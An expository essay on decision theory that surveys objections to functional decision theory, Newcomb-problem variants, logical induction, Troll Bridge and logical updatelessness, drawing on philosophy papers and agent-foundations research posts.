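Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and set out his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone being blackmailed over an indiscretion that would ruin them, who can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. It would have been better to be the sort of person nobody blackmails, but that is no longer an option.

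With realistic numbers, an FDT agent would pay the dollar too. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz's objection still applies if the blackmailer is accurate enough, but the case is then a milder version of Bomb.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If F returned "no children", the son probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A son who follows CDT stays childless and has a better life. A defender of FDT can say that the FDT son is acting on his own values, since he prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz can answer that the son already exists and won't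 stop existing if he stays childless.

Schwarz suggests that we can get most of the benefits of FDT by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride to hate giving in to blackmail will refuse, and blackmailers will leave it alone if they predict this. If he wanted an agent to do well in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This is sensible advice about upbringing, and perhaps about design, but it leaves open how an agent should act if it cares only about money and its designer doesn't want to change that.

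### Why ain'cha rich?

If Omega is accurate, people who take one box leave far richer on average than people who take two. One-boxers use this to defend their choice, traditionally with the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that FDT agents end up with more utility than their rivals.

Two-boxers reply that Omega offers the two groups different amounts of money. Most two-boxers find the opaque box empty and take all the money available, while most one-boxers find it full and leave $1,000 behind. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box and who will hope that you take both boxes, whether it is full or empty.

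The taunt can't be decisive by itself, because it would work just as well in the smoking lesion case. Abstainers are healthier than smokers there, so a healthy abstainer could ask a dying smoker why he isn't well if he's so smart. The smoker could answer that he has the lesion and that abstaining wouldn't have removed it. The argument succeeds only if the million depends on the choice in a way that cancer doesn't depend on smoking, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

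In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) constructs a case where the taunt fails altogether. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if most people would one-box, and otherwise leaves all the opaque boxes empty. Suppose the participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and think the two equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical should then treat her own choice as 80% reliable evidence of what the majority does. An EDT agent expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both, so she takes one. But everyone in the same population has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

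One-boxers can still be richer on average across many such populations, because most of them come from populations where the boxes are full. Whether one-boxers do better therefore depends on which people are compared, and the same is true of people who take the left box in Bomb. Averaged over everyone the predictor assesses, they save nearly $100 each, but MacAskill points out that among people who find a bomb, only those who take the right box survive.

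### A predictor one could build

Most philosophers treat Omega as a fantasy. Neal thinks this has kept them from seeing what to do, and he describes a predictor that a rich, unscrupulous person could build today. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as age, education or brain volume, and estimates how many people in each category one-box. To collect the data, the builder has to lie to an initial sample of people by telling them that the predictor already has some accuracy R. The builder then adjusts R until the claim is true for later participants.

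In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category where only 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category where 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice in each category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for some randomly chosen people in the larger category, it can correctly predict 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, which is accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

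The participants mustn't know too much. Suppose a philosophy graduate student knows that the predictor asked her only about her occupation, and that nearly all her fellow students two-box. Before choosing, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and both theories then recommend taking both boxes. Neal spends much of the paper examining when a participant can reasonably apply the overall accuracy to herself. For example, she can if she doesn't know her category, or if she knows it but has no reason to think it differs from the others.

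He argues that a participant should two-box. In the example, a town's Norwegians and Italians differ in religion, diet, reading and bowling skill. The predictor uses some of these facts and is right 80% of the time, but a participant doesn't know which facts it uses or how they bear on her choice. He thinks that if she knew every causal link between these facts and her choice, she would clearly take both boxes, just as she would smoke in the lesion case. Two-boxing is best whatever those links are, so it is also best when she doesn't know them.

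Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this reasoning. The agent's choice is evidence about the box before she learns the links, but not afterwards. He sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations, and thinks that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal responds with a version of the smoking lesion in which everybody wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so a craving is no evidence of the lesion. An EDT agent would apparently pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

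This is a good argument against EDT, but much of it doesn't affect FDT. An FDT agent also smokes in this version, because she supposes a different output without supposing a different lesion. She may well agree with him about the town too, since her bowling score doesn't depend on F.

One possible exception arises because the predictor's data come from other people's choices, and some of those people may reason as she does. If F returned something else, their choices would have been different too. With a prize a thousand times larger than the sure gain, even a slight dependence of this kind could be enough to make her one-box. But if the predictor goes by the majority in each category, a few like-minded people won't change its forecast unless the category is almost evenly split.

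### Prediction by simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could ever predict people almost perfectly. A decision may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks, so he thinks that accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts in the room. Such a simulation may be impossible in practice, but if it were possible, and if consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. A participant would then have to choose without knowing whether she was the real person or the simulation.

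He shows that a CDT agent in this position takes one box. If she is the real participant, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the gain from one-boxing is:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This assumes that the simulation cares what the real participant receives. If she cared only about herself, her choice as a simulation would do nothing for her, and CDT would recommend two-boxing again. (How to assign probabilities to being one copy or another is the subject of a later section.)

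On this account CDT always gives the right answer, and the intuition in favor of one-boxing comes from cases with near-perfect prediction, where CDT also recommends one-boxing. This position is attractive for human participants, but it depends on the claim that only a conscious simulation could predict so well. That claim fails for simple programs, because a predictor can read a short program and prove what it returns without running it. No simulation is run, so the program has no reason to suspect it might be one. In that case a CDT agent two-boxes, and the predictor, having proved that it will, leaves the box empty. Neal restricts his argument to humans, whereas Dai began with an AI on an ordinary digital computer. Neal agrees that one could easily predict such an AI by running a copy, but says that this isn't the standard Newcomb problem and may have a different answer.

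A further calculation is meant to show that the real and simulated participants shouldn't think of themselves as one person who must always act alike. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and that each of the four participants one-boxes with probability p, using independent random numbers. The real participant's expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it is eight cents more than the million she gets by always one-boxing. Copies can therefore do better by acting independently. This isn't a problem for UDT, because a UDT agent could maximize the same formula to choose p as a policy for all the copies, each using its own random numbers.

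### What can the agent change?

One attempt to reconcile CDT and FDT is to write the situation as a program that takes the agent's policy as a parameter:

```
env(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    fill the opaque box if prediction is "one box"
    choice = policy()
    choice = override()      # CDT version only
    return the money in the boxes chosen
```

Without the line marked as the CDT version, we can choose well by running env() with each policy and keeping the one that returns the most, which is "one box". This needs no special theory of counterfactuals, because both calls use the same policy. The extra line represents CDT's intervention, which replaces the agent's choice after Omega has made its prediction. If something could do this without Omega foreseeing it, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware, an agent with a one-boxing policy could take both boxes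 and leave with $1,001,000. On this view, CDT and FDT are correct for different environments, and they disagree only about whether the agent can intervene in the running program or can only choose its policy.

This is a helpful picture of the two calculations, but few defenders of CDT would accept it as a description of their view. They use the intervention to measure what an act contributes, given how things already are. They don't think an agent can surprise Omega, and they would still two-box if convinced that no such override ever happens. The search also has the same weakness as simple substitution, because it would choose two boxes if the prediction came from Nesov's agent2().

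Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, intervenes on the decision theory itself. He complains that philosophers say one theory does better than another without defining "doing well". He compares theories by the average utility that would result if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow the same theory, perhaps through education.

He also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT). On his definitions, EDT and CDT agents choose by averages over the population they belong to, while a PDT agent chooses the act she believes would be best for her in particular. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and that an agent gets a utility of 1 for doing what suits her and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits her and the average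 is 1.

Sjölander proves that no theory does better than PDT on his measure, assuming that agents have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses and that their theory affects their utility only through their acts. For PDT, having correct beliefs means knowing exactly what each act would bring you, which is such a strong assumption that the result isn't surprising.

In Newcomb's problem, the theorem doesn't apply because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory, which then affects her winnings directly. PDT and CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction rises when the policymaker imposes CDT in place of EDT. Then CDT and PDT do better than EDT when:

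Δ < (small sum) / (large sum)

With the usual amounts, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and sex, Δ is 0 and the policymaker should teach people to two-box. If the theory fully determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and she should teach them to one-box. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they lead to the same act, so the result for EDT also applies to FDT whenever an FDT agent one-boxes.

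### Facts and standards

EDT, FDT and the policymaker all have a threshold of 0.001 because each compares the increase in the chance of a full box with the $1,000 lost by one-boxing, divided by the $1 million in the full box. They differ in what they vary to measure that increase. The table gives the increase for a predictor that uses statistics and for one that runs the agent's own program.

| What we vary | Statistical predictor, 77% accurate | Predictor that runs the agent's program |
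|---|---|---|
| The act, as evidence (EDT) | 0.54 | About 1 |
| The act, by intervention (CDT) | 0 | 0, if the agent knows she isn't the simulation |
| The output of F (FDT) | Depends on whether people in the data reason as she does | About 1 |
| The theory everyone follows (Sjölander) | Depends on whether the predictor can detect the theory | About 1 |

The entries in each row differ because the facts about the predictor differ. We can investigate whether it uses nationality or a model of the agent's reasoning, whether the people in its data think alike, and whether the agent might be a simulation. Many apparent disagreements about Newcomb's problem come from different assumptions about these facts. For example, someone who one-boxes against a perfect simulator may hold the same decision theory as someone who two-boxes against a predictor that relies on church membership.

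Each column applies different standards to the same facts. More information about the predictor would not tell us whether to judge an act by what it is evidence of, by its effects, or by what follows from the function that produced it. Bomb is the clearest example. Both sides agree that the left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if she takes that box, and that committing to the left box before the prediction would have been worthwhile. They disagree about whether the value of that earlier commitment gives her a reason to take the left box now.

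A CDT theorist can agree that the hitchhiker's parents should have brought her up to pay the driver, and still hold that paying is irrational once she reaches the cash machine. An FDT theorist rejects any standard of rationality by which she is irrational for doing what saved her life. The policymaker's measure doesn't settle this, because it ranks theories by what happens when people follow them, and the CDT theorist is asking which act is rational once the ride is over.

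## What if the agent cannot prove what follows from its choice?

Most people would bet at even odds that the 87,653rd digit of pi isn't a 7, although they have no proof either way. An agent that acts only on proofs can't make this bet, or any other choice where it has good evidence about the consequences but no proof. Dai meant his "mathematical intuition" to handle such cases, but the usual theory of probability can't represent this kind of uncertainty.

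### Why ordinary probability is no help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the trouble to the rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because an implication with a true conclusion is true. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, similar reasoning gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 0. A perfect Bayesian therefore can't be unsure about anything that follows from what she knows, though she can still be unsure about other things, such as how a coin landed.

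The calculation in UDT1 fails if the mathematical intuition M follows the ordinary rules and has the source code of S. M then gives probability 1 to the output that S actually returns and 0 to all the others. To find the consequences of any other output, the agent would have to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero.

Some philosophers have proposed applying the rule only after somebody has proved the implication. That allows doubt about the digit but leaves open what probability to use until then. About 10% seems right, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why.

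### Prices for mathematical statements

Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.

Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set sensible prices well before the relevant proofs arrive.

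The traders in this market are programs. On day n, a trader uses the prices so far to decide how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must compute this strategy in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Each way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences gives a trader's holdings a possible value, provided the proofs so far haven't ruled out that assignment. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

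Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked about $10 by then, and it makes a sure profit of 50 cents on every later share. The trader exploits the market because it can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At least one sentence is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If these prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to keep the prices consistent with each other even when it can't tell which sentence is true.

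Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such stream of proofs, a program can compute prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Such prices might not exist if a trader's orders could jump as prices change. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is 40 cents, so everyone should buy, and false if its price is 60 cents, so everyone should sell. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that somewhere between buying and selling there is a price at which it does neither.

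### What logical induction guarantees

If no polynomial-time trader can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price stayed too low, a trader could keep buying and profit in the long run.

Another guarantee is closer to what Dai needed. If a program can quickly list an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if some of the proofs are extremely long and still far off. In a long series of Newcomb problems where Omega's program always returns the same answer as the agent's, a logical inductor would come to expect this match in each new problem before anyone had run either program.

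All these results are about the long run. The reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm has an "abysmal" running time and that no program can compute how soon its prices become accurate. No one can direct it to concentrate on a particular question either, such as the one an agent has to decide today.

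Logical induction also doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions about what would follow from a false statement. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, we can derive any statement from its negation, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor's probability for the negation falls towards zero, and its probabilities conditional on the negation may not make sense. An agent has the same difficulty working out what would follow from actions it won't take.

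### Actions the agent almost never takes

An agent can use a logical inductor as an evidential decision maker would, by conditioning on each action:

P(payoff | action) = P(payoff and action) / P(action)

In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose the price of "the agent takes the $10" is 0.1 cents, and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" is 0.09 cents. Then taking the $10 appears to yield nothing with probability 90%. If the only other possibility is getting the $10, the expected payoff of taking it is $1, so the agent takes the $5.

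The second price should be zero, so it is off by less than a tenth of a cent, and a trader that notices can earn only that much per share. As the agent keeps taking the $5, both prices may fall towards zero while their ratio stays wrong. If they fall fast enough, the total profit from correcting the error is finite, and the criterion allows the error to last forever. The agent avoids the better option because it expects little from it, so it never gathers the experience that would correct this expectation.

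A standard remedy in machine learning is forced exploration, where the agent occasionally acts at random. In his post *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski compares this with Nesov's chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. A probabilistic agent can take any action to which it assigns a probability of zero, or one below some small number ε. It can also use an outside source of randomness to try each action with probability ε. Nesov's rule keeps the agent from ruling out an action by logic, and random exploration also gives it some experience of every action.

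This works for the $5 and the $10, because after enough random choices the agent learns that taking the $10 pays $10. But if one option is a button that destroys the world, an agent that presses it with probability 1 in 1,000 each round has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 rounds.

An agent that explores can also learn the wrong policy. In a repeated Newcomb problem, suppose Omega can predict what the agent normally does but not when it will explore. An agent that normally one-boxes gets $1,000,000 a round. When it explores by two-boxing, the opaque box is still full, so it gets $1,001,000. It concludes that two-boxing is better and starts doing so by default. Omega then leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 a round, and nothing when it explores by one-boxing. Two-boxing still appears to be $1,000 better. The agent has accurately measured the effect of changing a single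 action while Omega's prediction stays fixed, which is how CDT evaluates the choice, but it needed to know what would happen if its usual output changed.

The agent could instead experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. It would then avoid destroying the world, as long as it already suspects what the button does. But if it wrongly believes that a harmless action is disastrous, it will never try the action and learn that it is harmless.

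### An agent that is too clever for its predictor

More computing power doesn't always help either. Agent Simulates Predictor is a Newcomb problem in which the agent can think for much longer than Omega. Omega searches for a proof, up to some length N, that the agent will one-box. If it finds one, it puts the million in the opaque box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. The agent searches for proofs about its payoffs, but its own limit is so much higher than N that it can work through Omega's entire search. The reasoning then goes as follows:

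1. The agent reproduces Omega's search and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it two-boxes.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it two-boxes again.
4. The agent therefore two-boxes in either case. If Omega's proof system proves only true statements, Omega can't have found a proof of one-boxing, so the box is empty.

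The agent gets $1,000. A program whose entire code is "return one box" gets $1,000,000, because Omega can prove almost immediately what the program will do. A proof-searching agent with a much lower limit might also get the million. It couldn't reproduce Omega's search, but it might find a short proof that Omega's forecast will match its choice, and Omega could follow the agent's whole calculation.

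The stronger agent also cannot gain by making Omega's forecast wrong. If it finds that the box is empty and one-boxes anyway, it gets nothing. It might be able to prove that any decision that relies on a proof longer than N earns at most $1,000, but Slepnev's algorithm cannot use this fact because it compares actions, not ways of arriving at them.

One possible response is that this Omega isn't really predicting the agent. The agent's deliberation is too long for Omega to follow, so the forecast doesn't depend on it, and two-boxing is correct. The problem also rewards agents for being easy to predict as well as for what they choose, so it falls outside the class of fair problems that Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers. I don't think it is a mere trick, though, because anyone who must decide whether to trust a more capable party can go only by the part of its reasoning they can follow.

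To get the million, the strong agent would have to decide to one-box without using what it could learn about the box, and its reasoning would have to be short enough for Omega to check. The next section covers whether an agent should set aside a mathematical discovery in this way.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which the agent goes wrong even though nobody is predicting it by a weaker search. Demski presents it as a story about a troll. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that the agent's own proof system is inconsistent:

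```
world():
    if agent() is "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

The agent is essentially modal UDT, which first looks for a proof that some action yields the best payoff. Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so crossing should be safe. PA can't prove its own consistency, so we would expect an agent that relies on PA to be unable to prove that crossing is safe. Surprisingly, the agent also proves that crossing is fatal.

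Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument, which PA can carry out, is:

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can always get 0 from the stream, so it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing. It follows that PA proves the agent doesn't cross.
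4. From this, PA can prove anything about crossing, including that it yields 10. This is the first thing the agent looks for. PA can check that the agent finds such a proof and acts on it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, which turned up in the five-and-ten problem, PA proves B outright.

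The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because the argument relies on it. Modal UDT has the rule built into its search, and the rule makes the agent cross in step 4.

A reader of Demski's post thought the argument sounded sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. I had therefore better not cross. Demski replied that someone considering a chess move should work out where it leads before deciding that they would have to be mad to play it. Otherwise they may be reasoning in a circle, avoiding the move because it looks mad when it looks that way only because they avoid it.

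I find Demski's reply convincing, partly because the same problem arises when the agent can weigh risks. This version assigns probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, wading if there is a tie. It also crosses if it has given crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Wading has the higher expected payoff, so the agent must have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns "if I can prove it, it's true" into a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent never crosses.

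If the agent thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected payoff of 9.99998. Even if an explosion had a payoff of −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would still wade, because it is certain that crossing would cause one. Its reasoning includes no estimate of the risk, so it isn't being cautious.

Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". The agent gives up something harmless because it treats crossing as evidence of a defect in itself, just as an EDT agent treats smoking as evidence of a lesion. He takes this as a sign that proof-based agents are a kind of evidential agent, because they evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

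### Can experience get the agent across?

Demski considers whether an agent could learn that crossing is safe by sometimes crossing at random. If the troll counts exploration as a bad reason to cross, an argument like the one above still applies. He claims that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again, but he leaves out the details.

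Demski had made a similar claim in an earlier discussion, and the post *Passing Troll Bridge* replied that the argument looked sketchy and that some logical inductors might cross the bridge. The argument requires a proof of disaster to make the agent expect disaster. That is plausible in a standard logical inductor, where traders can safely bet large sums on anything with a proof. It is less clear when proofs move prices more slowly and a trader with most of the money favors crossing.

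Demski accepts that a looser connection between proof and belief can block the argument. But he considers this an unprincipled escape, because an agent that tightened the connection would improve its beliefs about mathematics and get a worse payoff. By contrast, a simple learning program that never reasons about proofs can cross every time if it starts out expecting crossing to be good. If it has the bad luck to start out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, is blown up each time, and reasonably learns to stay away.

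### Conditionals and counterfactuals

A logical conditional describes what the agent can infer from the statement that its program returns a certain output, together with everything else it knows. A logical counterfactual is supposed to describe what would happen if the program returned that output. Both cases suggest that an agent can be right about the conditionals and still choose badly.

| | What the agent infers | What it seemingly should consider |
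|---|---|---|
| Agent Simulates Predictor | One-boxing pays $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 | One-boxing pays $1,000,000, two-boxing pays $1,000 |
| Troll Bridge | Crossing pays −10 | Crossing pays 10 |

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent holds too much fixed because it treats Omega's forecast as settled. In Troll Bridge, it makes the opposite mistake by reasoning as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, though crossing a bridge can't do that. Holding more facts fixed across the board, or fewer, is therefore not enough, and a theory of counterfactuals has to let some mathematical facts vary with the choice while keeping others fixed.

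The right-hand column is also less certain for Omega than for the troll. If the strong agent deliberated just as long but chose differently, Omega still wouldn't find a short proof. The agent gets the million only if we also suppose that it reaches its decision more simply, and it isn't obvious that a question about its output should include that assumption.

### Candidate theories

TDT and FDT use a graph to specify what varies with the agent's choice. An agent using either theory could set its output to "cross" while holding the consistency of PA fixed, because PA's consistency isn't downstream of that output. This gives the right answer in Troll Bridge, but only if the agent already has the graph. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't clear how a change to one node should spread to the others. In a case like Agent Simulates Predictor, the dispute is entirely about whether there should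 be an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast.

Another possible criterion is proof length, which Slepnev's readers had suggested as a test for spurious proofs. Eisenstat invented Troll Bridge as a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length. According to Demski, these counterfactuals generalize the chicken rule and fail for the same reason it does. He sees no easy way to give up the rule, though, because without it the agent is again vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

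Demski compares several further accounts in his 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. The simplest identifies counterfactuals with conditionals, as EDT does. In its favor, he claims he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Troll Bridge counts against this account, because the agent's conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

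At the other extreme, an agent could adopt almost any counterfactuals, much as a Bayesian can start from almost any prior. The only firm requirement is that its counterfactual for any action it takes must match what actually happens. The agent can then cross the bridge, because it can expect crossing to yield 10 regardless of what it has proved about crossing. But this freedom also permits two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and experience may never correct it.

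Demski illustrates this with boxes of $1 and $10 and a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent mostly believes that the contents of the large box don't depend on its choice. When it one-boxes in some round as an experiment and gets $10, it concludes that taking both boxes would have paid $11. A trader that correctly bet that two-boxing would pay $1 then appears to have lost its money. The agent never observes what two-boxing would have paid in that round, so nothing contradicts the $11 estimate.

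He hopes for a theory between these extremes. The agent's counterfactuals would approach its conditionals as it gained experience, but it wouldn't calculate one from the other, so a proof about crossing wouldn't force it to change its counterfactual. Suppose PA proves that crossing is fatal. The agent could still expect 10 from crossing and cross for that reason. This is a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the proof would be wrong. A proof that crossing is fatal therefore no longer implies that it is fatal, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and PA has no such proof. The agent's conditional expectation can then be 10 as well, so the two expectations agree in reality and differ only in the hypothetical case where PA proves that crossing is fatal.

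This is an ingenious solution, but Demski hadn't worked out which axioms would produce it. One possibility he mentions is to build the theory on conditional bets, which pay out if the agent takes the action and are refunded if it doesn't. In the example with the boxes, the trader that bet on $1 from two-boxing would get its money back. A logical inductor can already imitate such bets by combining bets on ordinary sentences, but then a proof that crossing is fatal would change their price. Demski therefore wants conditional bets whose price doesn't change in response to the proof. This requires giving up the formula for conditional probability above, even in cases where it doesn't involve dividing by zero, and he knew of no philosopher who had done that.

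If the agent reasons about counterfactuals in a separate system, the troll could adapt by blowing up the bridge whenever that system is inconsistent, and the original argument may apply again. The argument fails if the system is too weak to reason about its own proofs. But a system that learns from experience might come to imitate logical reasoning, and the troll could then look for something like an inconsistency there. If the troll ends up punishing every possible reason for crossing, the bridge is impassable, and the agent makes no mistake by staying off it.

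Demski didn't expect any of his accounts to solve counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker or the transparent-box problem. In those problems, the agent may fully understand what each action would lead to, given what it has observed, and still do better by choosing as if it hadn't made those observations.

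## Should the agent act on what it has learned?

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent hands over $100 after a coin lands heads, because Omega would have paid it $10,000 after tails. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin, which could have landed either way, with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega announces that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 for an even digit.

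An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so it expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950 more than refusing, just as with the coin. But by the time Omega asks, the agent can check the digit. The 10,000th digit isn't odd in any possible world, so no version of the agent will collect the $10,000. Should it still pay because it once didn't know the digit?

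### What would Omega be predicting?

It isn't clear that the offer makes sense. If it concerns the 10,001st digit, which is 5, Omega has to decide whether to pay out, and for that it needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. Running the agent won't help if the agent calculates the digit itself, because it will get 5. Nesov's Omega therefore finds where the agent's program tests the digit, replaces the result with "even", and runs the edited program to see whether it pays.

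This is easy when the test is a separate line of code, and much harder when the agent's knowledge of the digit is spread through obscure code. One commenter asked how Omega would work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and concluded that Omega's answer must be more or less arbitrary. The commenter thought the problem was well defined if Omega asked only what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, but an agent that checks the digit itself would discover that it had been lied to.

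Researchers ran into the same obstacle at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt that gave each complete theory a "quality", the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. Each statement then got the quality of the best theory that includes it. This seemed to work until Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

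Surgery also gives the agent a more ordinary reason to pay. If its calculation comes out "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the agent itself is the edited copy Omega is running. It might then pay without caring about impossible worlds, much as Neal's participant one-boxes because she might be a simulation. The harder question arises only if the agent is sure of its arithmetic and Omega predicts it in some other way.

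### How much should the agent forget?

A 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, gives a simple argument for paying. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor that will face the mugging with plenty of computing power. Its only decision is whether the successor will pay, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays.

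Updateless agents are supposed to always do what they would have committed themselves to, without needing such arrangements. So the AI should pay too, even once the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Under this position, called logical updatelessness, the AI must never revise its "logical prior", the probabilities it assigns to mathematical statements.

With a coin, there is a natural point to go back to, just before the toss. Pi has no such point, because only the agent's own ignorance has changed, so someone has to choose a stage of that ignorance. Paying is worthwhile if P(odd) × $10,000 is more than P(even) × $100, which means that P(odd) must be above 1/101, or about 1%. The four stages below, with made-up probabilities, give different answers:

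| What the agent has done so far | P(odd) | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no thinking, so its beliefs are arbitrary | 0.1% | −$89.90 |
| Enough to know that it can't guess digits of pi | 50% | $4,950 |
| A rough calculation that suggests the digit is even | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| The full calculation | 0% | −$100 |

Going back as far as possible doesn't help, because the earliest beliefs are the worst.

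Dai raised the same difficulty in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe capable of producing either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to give each other control, since half a chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is better than half a chance of 10¹⁰.

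Dai asked how far this reasoning should go, and what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. Nesov first answered that the two agents need to set aside only the knowledge they don't share. Both can calculate the digit, so the paperclip agent keeps control. But before calculating it, that agent would have rewritten itself to give control away. Nesov changed his mind more than once over this and finally said he no longer knew the correct decision.

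Dai also gave a less exotic example, in which two people who want different things are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight each person's goals will get, or leave the AI to work out a fair bargain once it knows how hard each goal is to achieve. The second plan uses more information, but by then one person may have nothing left to bargain with.

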